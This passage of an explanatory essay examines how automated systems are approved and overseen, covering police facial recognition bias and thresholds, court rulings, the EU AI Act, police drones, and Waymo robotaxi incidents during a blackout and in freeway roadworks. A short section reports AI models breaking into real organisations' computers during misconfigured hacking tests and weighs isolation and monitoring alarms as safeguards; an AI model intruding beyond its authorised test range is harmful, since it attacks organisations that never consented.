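A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for white suspects and 1,000 for Black suspects, and 100 people in each group are in the database. At NPL's rates, the searches would find 99 of those 100 in each group. They would also produce less than one false lead for white suspects but about 50 for Black suspects, so about a third of all leads for Black suspects would point to innocent people. If half of the Black suspects were in the database, about one in twenty leads from searches for them would be false. The shares of suspects in the database are invented, and real pictures are often worse than those used in laboratory tests.

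In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton. A software search by Thames Valley Police had matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. In New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026), he said he had never visited the city. According to Biometric Update, officers handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had also compared the pictures themselves, but acknowledged in writing that bias in the software may have led to the arrest. Choudhury is claiming damages. Big Brother Watch also lists a roofer from Harlesden whom the authorities took to court.

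These cases don't show how often wrongful arrests happen. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

### The stricter threshold that police gave up

Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation with the Guardian, revealed in December 2025 that the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, had raised the match threshold in 2024 after learning that the technology was biased. The change greatly reduced the bias, but the NPCC reversed it the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

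The inspectorate has since confirmed the main facts. According to Biometric Update's summary of its account, the NPCC told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month, after feedback from police. Liberty Investigates reports that chiefs were first warned in September. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard about the bias only a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator sooner.

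The police had a reasonable argument, since the stricter setting also removed correct matches and a match is supposed to be only a starting point for an investigation. Out of every 1,000 searches, about 420 gave a possible match at the old threshold but not at the new one. Whether the police should have kept those leads depends on how many were correct. If pursuing a wrong lead wastes an hour of a detective's time and losing a correct one is ten times as bad, then under the formula the police should keep the leads as long as more than one in eleven is correct. If officers go straight from a match to an arrest, a wrong lead might instead be ten times as bad as losing a correct one, and more than ten in eleven would have to be correct.

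So the right threshold depends on what officers do with a match, and the inspectorate found that investigators sometimes acted on one without corroborating it. A match does not meet the legal requirement for identification evidence, but in a Home Office survey of people who use the database, roughly a third were wrong or unsure about this. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two forces had audited the correct number of searches and seven had not appointed an auditor. A low threshold is defensible if investigators are careful, but the police chose one without knowing whether theirs were.

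It was also the wrong group to decide alone, because police forces feel the loss of a lead directly, while a person like Choudhury bears most of the harm from a false one. Somebody else should set the limit, as with car makers and their acceptance criteria.

### Being watched without any error

Police argue that the benefits are large and the errors few. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of the force's 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspected rapists. The force told TechRadar that the cameras have now led to more than 3,000 arrests in two years (*UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*). Retrospective searches can also protect privacy in one respect. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*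 points out that police who can search a database have less need to circulate a suspect's picture through the media.

Mike Neville, a detective who founded a Met unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces, asks in the New Statesman why the money is going into technology and not staff. He obtained figures showing that the force identified 10,431 people from images in the year to March 2025. Software identified 2,126 of them and people identified the rest. The figures don't show how long each identification took, though, and the software may be cheaper even if it finds fewer people.

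Civil liberties groups also complain about errors, but many of their objections would still apply if the cameras made none. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, says in Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* that nobody should be monitored without suspicion of wrongdoing. Jack Coulson of Big Brother Watch told Computer Weekly that cameras in London's theatre district would make people give up their privacy to see a play.

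The police reply that the system deletes the biometric data of people who don't match, and that it cannot identify anyone who isn't on a watchlist. An officer with a wanted poster also looks at everyone who passes, and few people mind. This is a good answer to the claim that each scan harms the person scanned. It is a weaker answer to the worry about what the cameras make possible, because one officer can't watch a whole city. Deletion is also a policy, which a later government could change while keeping the same cameras. More accurate software wouldn't remove this worry, since it would also be more useful to someone who wants to track his opponents.

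### What the courts have decided

The first major case in England and Wales turned on this distinction. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police after the force used live facial recognition near him, once on a shopping street and once at a protest outside an arms fair. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully for three reasons:

1. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.
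2. The force's assessment of the effect on data protection was deficient.
3. The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as equality law required.

None of these depended on a high error rate. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but thought the force had to check anyway.

But the Bridges judgment only partly supports opponents of the cameras, because the court also held that the interference with Bridges' own rights was proportionate to the benefits. His lawyers argued that the court should also count the effect on the thousands of other people the cameras scanned. The judges answered that a negligible effect does not become serious just because it happens to many people. That reasoning seems hasty, because small harms can add up. A factory that adds a trace of soot to each of a million people's lungs has done something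 worth regulating, even if none of them would notice. Similarly, a city in which police can scan everyone may differ from one in which they scan a single street.

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the second major challenge, against the Met's policy of September 2024. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, dismissed it in April 2026, finding that the policy had enough constraints to meet the legal standard that the force in *Bridges* had failed. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, stresses that the claimants had asked only whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough, so their defeat doesn't establish that every deployment under it is justified.

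### A ban with exceptions, and a bill

The European Union has gone further. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
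- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The country must also have passed a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if it is refused. The ban doesn't cover retrospective searches, which the Act treats as high-risk and regulates less strictly.

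These conditions apply however accurate the software is. Using a perfectly accurate camera to look for shoplifters would still break the law, and using one to check for every registered sex offender at a carnival probably would too. The Act therefore combines two of the views described earlier. It sets a norm against scanning the public and lets an accountable authority make exceptions for certain missions.

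Britain is moving towards its own law on facial recognition. The government consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026 and received 13,845 responses. According to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*, a consistent theme was that police use should be exceptional rather than routine. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office promised a law that would limit facial recognition to cases where officers believe wanted people could be in the area. The law would also require independent bias tests and create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules.

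Twelve campaign groups want something closer to the European model. In a joint statement described in Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, they propose restricting live recognition to threats to life, serious crimes, and searches for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking. A judge or independent body would authorise each deployment, and police would have to keep the cameras away from schools, places of worship, health centres, polling stations and protests. The main difference from the government's plan is that the groups want someone outside the police to approve each deployment beforehand, whereas the watchdog powers the Home Office has described mostly apply afterwards.

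William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the government's direction but says much is missing. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026), he asks who will determine whether a particular use works and is acceptable. The bill that should contain the answer had not yet gone before Parliament.

UK government officials want to use live facial recognition at transport hubs and public events to find people who are in the country unlawfully, possibly including some who have overstayed a visa, which is a civil matter and not a crime. Trials at Holyhead port recorded 10,264 faces and two alerts, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry*. Even if the cameras were as accurate there as in Croydon, someone who accepts a scan to catch a rapist may still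 refuse one to catch a student whose visa ran out last month.

### Police drones

Drones give the police a camera they can move. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police plans to use more of both. Its head, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail if criminals get ahead of it in technology.

Police drones can do a great deal of good. A drone may reach an emergency before a patrol car and show officers whether a man in the street is holding a gun or a drill, which could save his life. It can follow a stolen motorbike without a chase through traffic. It can also search a dark hillside for a missing walker with a heat-sensing camera. In that search, as with a self-driving car, missing a person is much worse than a false alarm, because a rescuer sent to a sheep wastes ten minutes, while a walker the software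 misses may die. If a miss is counted as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the drone should report anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being a person.

The next day the same drone might fly over a demonstration. Nobody there is in danger, and a system that reported every faint resemblance to a wanted person would repeatedly send officers into the crowd. The police would need a far higher threshold, or might have to do without recognition software entirely. Contextual integrity similarly implies that police shouldn't later use footage from a rescue to list who was at a protest.

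Most objections to drones are not about errors. A drone films whatever lies beneath it on the way to a call, including gardens, and the people below can't tell whom it is watching or why. They also can't avoid it, whereas the British Transport Police offered other routes to passengers who didn't want to pass the cameras at the London stations. Webster expects facial recognition to become part of drones and of the cameras officers wear, which would make recognition hard to avoid as well.

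A case from Baltimore shows that a camera can be too intrusive even without identifying anyone. In 2020 the city's police had piloted planes photograph most of Baltimore during the day, which drones could also do. Each person was little more than a dot, so no software could have recognised a face. A federal appeals court still held in 2021 that using the pictures without a warrant violated the US Constitution, because police could follow a dot from a crime scene to a front door and work out who lived there.

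Police could meet some of these objections by keeping the camera level until the drone reaches the scene, publishing a log of flights, and deleting footage that no investigation needs. They should also make the drone easy to see, whereas a military commander wants a reconnaissance drone to stay hidden. These measures would make a flight to an emergency easy to accept, but they would do much less to make routine patrols over a neighbourhood acceptable, where the purpose is to watch people in case something happens.

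### What better measurement could settle

Police figures on live recognition measure false alarms well but misses hardly at all, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. A force could find out by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk through the crowd. If the cameras caught only half of them, the benefits per scan would look quite different. The volunteers should come from all the main ethnic groups, since a system can also fail by missing some groups more often than others.

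The claim that cameras reduce crime needs a better test too. The Met reported that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% during the pilot compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. But crime may have been falling elsewhere, or some of it may have moved to the next district. If the Met randomly chose which of 40 similar areas got the cameras first, it could compare them with the rest and have a far more convincing answer within a year or two.

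For retrospective searches, police forces mostly need to keep records. If they logged what happened after every match, they could work out how many leads between the two thresholds were correct, and whether more were wrong for Black suspects than for white ones. The bias may soon be a smaller problem. The Home Office says independent tests found replacement software highly accurate and free of bias, and that forces can start using it in 2027. Outsiders should be able to check that claim at the threshold police use, because the last threshold changed twice within weeks.

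None of this would or should change Garbett's mind, because she objects to monitoring people whom nobody suspects. Researchers could still test part of what her side fears by comparing attendance at a clinic or a march when police announce cameras nearby and when they don't. A large drop would be strong evidence of harm, even if every alert was correct. If attendance stayed the same, she could reply that people can get used to something that is wrong.

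People who would accept the cameras if they never made a mistake are arguing about thresholds, and tests can bring them closer together. Those who would still object want limits on who goes on the list, where the cameras may go and how long the police keep the pictures. In Britain, the decision on those limits falls to Parliament, because laboratory tests can't settle it and police chiefs shouldn't make it alone. Judges would share in it if Parliament gave them the job of approving each deployment.

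## When a system leaves the setting it was approved for

An approval covers one mission in one operating environment, so people who agreed to it can still disagree about what should happen when either changes. Parliament can limit police cameras to finding dangerous suspects, but a few years later somebody may want to use them for something else. Roads and weather, which are part of the operating environment, change much faster than laws do.

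Some regulators and engineers want to settle acceptable behaviour before deployment by defining the approved setting, testing the system inside it, and requiring a new approval for use anywhere else. Others doubt that any definition written in advance can cover an open environment. They would approve a system provisionally, monitor it, and keep changing its software and its limits. Under either approach, the system has to detect when it has left its approved setting and then do something safe.

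### Noticing the exit

A driverless car can easily check some limits of its operational design domain, the conditions its developer designed it for. It can compare its position with a map, measure the light, and test whether its sensors work. Unfamiliar scenes are harder to detect. Engineers can train software to flag images unlike anything in its training data, but the software sometimes raises false alarms, and when it misses an unfamiliar scene, the car keeps driving as normal.

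Osborne and Hawkins, who tried their method on an office delivery robot, advise engineers to monitor the conditions that make a system unsafe, which are often different from the events that cause them. Rain, for example, is dangerous because it covers lenses and makes surfaces slippery. Reliable sensors can detect both problems, but no forecast can predict exactly where the next shower will fall.

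A system that leaves its normal domain can sometimes continue safely under tighter limits, such as a lower top speed. The *reduced operational domain model* of Osborne and Hawkins describes the conditions in which it can do so. An earlier proposal by Colwell and colleagues covered only faults in the vehicle, and Osborne and Hawkins add changes in the surroundings. Their example is a robot that can use an infrared camera when the light falls to 11 lux, roughly the level under a street lamp.

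| Light | Infrared camera | State | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 11 lux | Working | Inside the domain | Drive normally |
| 11 lux or less, lamps out | Working | Reduced domain | Keep to a lower speed |
| 11 lux or less, lamps out | Failed | Unsafe | Go to a safe state at once |

The robot has to monitor the light level, the lamps and the camera. It also has to check that it has slowed down, and its designers need a plan in case it hasn't.

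When the light improves, the robot can speed up again. But if passing clouds made the light level fluctuate around 11 lux, the robot could keep speeding up and slowing down. Osborne and Hawkins therefore want engineers to build in *hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving a state. For example, the robot could slow down at 11 lux but speed up only above 15.

A system can detect a problem and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed but drove on when it should have stopped. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company responded the same day by narrowing the cars' "approved scope of operation" to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. These limits relied on weather information and maps,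 so they could fail if the forecast was wrong. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

### Choosing a safe state

A system that cannot continue safely, even under tighter limits, should enter a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state such as being stopped at the roadside. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available at the time, which may still be high. Osborne and Hawkins suggest moving the machine to wherever it is least in the way.

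Moving to a safer place can also be dangerous. Suppose a car with a failing sensor has stopped in a motorway lane, and each minute it stays there carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that another vehicle hits it. Driving to the hard shoulder carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a crash, after which the car is almost completely safe. With these invented figures, the car should stay where it is if help will arrive within five minutes, and move if help will take longer. The best fallback therefore depends partly on how quickly the operator responds.

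The usual fallbacks for cars, drones and ships can each become the hazard.

| Fallback | Why it usually works | When it is the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A car stops | Slow traffic can go around it | On a motorway, or in the path of an ambulance |
| A drone lands at once | It spends less time in the air with a fault | Over a crowd or a busy road |
| A drone flies home | The operator keeps the landing site clear | When its battery is low, or a rescue helicopter has entered its route |
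| A ship holds position | Other vessels have room to pass | In a shipping lane, or when the current is stronger than its thrusters |

A ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other, and international rules require other vessels under power to keep clear of it. A drone coming down over a school playground has no such signal, and the children would not know what it meant.

Operators can choose a different fallback for each part of a route. A delivery drone might fly home if it has a problem in the first kilometre, and land in the nearest of several empty fields if the problem occurs later. If one of those fields hosts a fair on Saturday, the operator needs a new fallback even though the drone's route and equipment are the same.

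### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had planned for dark lights by having its cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes wait for a remote assistant to confirm that they can go.

In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) states that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., with little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal. The assistants fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

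A small shortage of assistants can cause long delays. Suppose they can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 50. After half an hour, 300 requests are unanswered, and a car that sends a new one will wait at the junction for seven and a half minutes.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to a company statement in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), so each car was able to handle a single dark junction. The trouble arose because hundreds of cars needed help at about the same time. Operational design domains usually describe the conditions one vehicle may meet, so a fleet can face conditions nobody planned for while every car is still inside its own domain.

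Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. (SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times.)

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the consequences for emergency crews. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other fire engines. Another stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold, on a day when they already had about 40% more emergency calls than usual. The city admits that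 it cannot use its records to fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that a whole district has lost power. It also planned an update to make them cross dark junctions "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive reports. These changes make sense for another power cut but could be wrong for an earthquake, when the road beyond the junction may be blocked or cracked. Philip Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. San Francisco also wants companies to write emergency plans, test them with public agencies, and update them as their fleets grow.

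Even a good plan for each car may not be enough. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car separately.

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and companies must answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. These rules would have helped during the blackout. Twenty-one minutes after San Francisco sent its first "avoid the area" message for a fire that evening, a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to get a Waymo car removed from a street it was blocking. But an order has to reach the cars, and Axios' *Power outage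 shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

During the power cut, cars stopped because their software had too little confidence to proceed. On freeways, several cars drove into roadworks at speed because the software either did not recognise the closure or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards.

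The spring events in this table come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn counts come from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on Waymo's later filing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into closed freeway sections in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
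| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes, after which Waymo narrows the cars' scope of operation |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

NHTSA, the federal regulator, acknowledged the first recall, of 3,871 vehicles, in a letter dated 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

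The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed the November ban by changing Waymo's permit (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they repeatedly entered roadworks where people were working. The DMV pointed to three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and another that tried the next day to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city that had them.

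Waymo stresses that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but 24 entries are too few for that to be much reassurance. Even if each entry had a one-in-ten chance of causing a collision, the fleet would have had about an 8% chance of avoiding one in all 24. Road workers behind cones also have good reason to expect no traffic there.

The count doesn't show whether the June repair worked. The table has 13 entries in 38 days of spring and 11 in 40 days of autumn, but Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and by autumn it served a larger area. As with the school buses, a fair comparison requires the number of closures its cars encountered in each period.

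Eighteen of the 24 entries appear to have happened on four days. The test-driving arithmetic used earlier assumes that failures are independent, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones. Thousands of uneventful trips past familiar roadworks are therefore weak evidence of how the cars will handle a new layout. Because other cars are likely to repeat a mistake, the operator can close a stretch of freeway to the whole fleet as soon as one car enters it wrongly. Near Burlingame, three cars entered the same closure, so the operator must have had no such safeguard or one that acted too slowly.

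On 19 November Waymo filed another recall for the closed lanes, with the final repair still unfinished, and a separate one for junctions where a person directs traffic. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes the crash behind the second recall. In May a car stopped at an officer's signal, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors, and the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November. An officer's hand signal temporarily replaces the junction's ordinary rules, so the software must keep following it even when the officer is out of sight.

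### The same camera with a different mission

A system's mission can change even if its behavior doesn't. A robotaxi films the street to avoid hitting people, and police may later want the footage as evidence. Police in San Francisco and Arizona have served search warrants on robotaxi companies to get it. A warrant gives the request a clear legal basis because a judge must first find good reason to think the footage will help with a particular crime.

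A request for footage of one crime, such as the stabbing outside the clinic, is easy to defend. But the 829 robotaxis in the blackout area could film most of its streets in a day. A judge who approves requests one at a time never decides whether the city should have such a camera network, and the passers-by who appear in the footage have no chance to object. Companies could reduce the problem by deleting footage quickly and publishing how many requests they receive and grant.

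US Customs and Border Protection uses large, remotely piloted Predator drones to watch the country's borders. In May 2020 it sent one over Minneapolis, more than 200 miles from Canada, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The agency said other federal law enforcement agencies had asked for live video. In June 2025 it flew Predators over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, and said the drones were supporting federal officers.

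The agency argues that the law allows it to help other law enforcement agencies when they ask. American courts have generally allowed police to look down from public airspace without a warrant, although the Baltimore ruling limits their tracking of people. Members of Congress and civil liberties groups objected that watching protesters from the air discourages people from protesting. They also questioned why a border agency was doing it.

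The flights may have been lawful, but the arrangement makes it hard to say who should answer for them. The border agency can say it was only responding to a request, and the requesting agency can say it doesn't run the drones. A better rule would require the requesting agency to state its purpose in writing and a senior official outside both agencies to approve the flight.

### A test range that was not closed

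Sometimes a system's surroundings change by accident while its mission stays the same. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the computer systems of real organisations during misconfigured security tests.

In a hacking test, a model is assigned to break into computers that engineers have set up as targets on a closed test range. If it does the same on a live network, it is intruding without authorisation on an organisation that never agreed to take part.

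Supporters of strict boundaries can fairly argue that a range should have no route to the outside world and that someone other than its builders should confirm this before each test. Supporters of monitoring can reply that this was presumably the plan, and that people make mistakes setting up networks. An alarm that stops the test when a model contacts an unlisted computer would limit the damage. Using both measures would be a small burden compared with the harm of breaking into a stranger's systems.

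### Fresh approval or continual updating

Approval is slow. In November 2025 the DMV approved a larger area for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo also needed the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan, and requested that approval in *Advice Letter 0004*. The commission's staff ruled on 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026), nearly nine months after the DMV's approval. The commission did not cause the whole delay, because Waymo's plan dated from January and the company later amended its request. By contrast, Waymo put its flood limits in place on the day of the incident.

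The commission also asked whether companies should submit a new 30-day attestation when they make certain changes to their operational design domain, and gave freeway driving as an example. Waymo opposed this in its January 2026 filing, arguing that the attestation is meant to ensure that new companies get experience on California's roads before they carry passengers, and that Waymo already has plenty of that experience.

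The following months showed that Waymo's city experience was a poor guide to freeway roadworks. But a 30-day waiting period might not have revealed the problem either. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo's robotaxis began using California freeways in November 2025, and the first California entries in the recall report came about six months later. A rare hazard can easily fail to appear during a waiting period. A regulator would learn more by requiring the cars to drive past many kinds of closure with a trained person at the wheel.

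Fresh approval still has an important advantage because someone other than the company decides whether a repair is good enough. Waymo returned to the freeways in June after its own repair, and its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Updates can also create faults, as the software release behind the school bus recall did. Under the November ban, Waymo's cars can't return until the company convinces the DMV that they can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles.

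A reasonable compromise is to let companies narrow a system's limits immediately, without permission, but require approval to widen them again. A company may hesitate to take its cars off a road, however, if it might wait nine months to return them. Regulators could promise a faster review to companies that restrict their systems early and report the fault in full.

Better records would make it easier to choose between continual updating and fresh approval. Continual updating looks better if errors per thousand closures fall after each update, and if the company's own monitors find most errors before the police or passengers do. Fresh approval looks better if the same fault keeps returning, or if outside testers find serious problems in updates the company thought were ready. Regulators could test whether outside review helps by sending a random half of major updates to outside testers before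 release and comparing how those updates and the rest perform on the road.

Outsiders can't make these comparisons if companies keep the data secret. Topcu and colleagues want safety arguments to adapt in a way that everyone affected can see. Waymo first claimed its blackout figures were confidential, then released the totals. San Francisco still doesn't have the time and place of each stop, which it wants for planning emergency routes.

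For the freeway ban, Waymo could aim for about 3,000 encounters with closures without an error, as with the school buses. The closures would have to differ in layout, lighting and signs, and include some that aren't on any map.

Such tests can't show whether police should have the robotaxi's footage or whether a border drone should watch a protest, because the cameras worked as intended in both cases. Using a system for a new mission should require a new decision by someone with the power to refuse.
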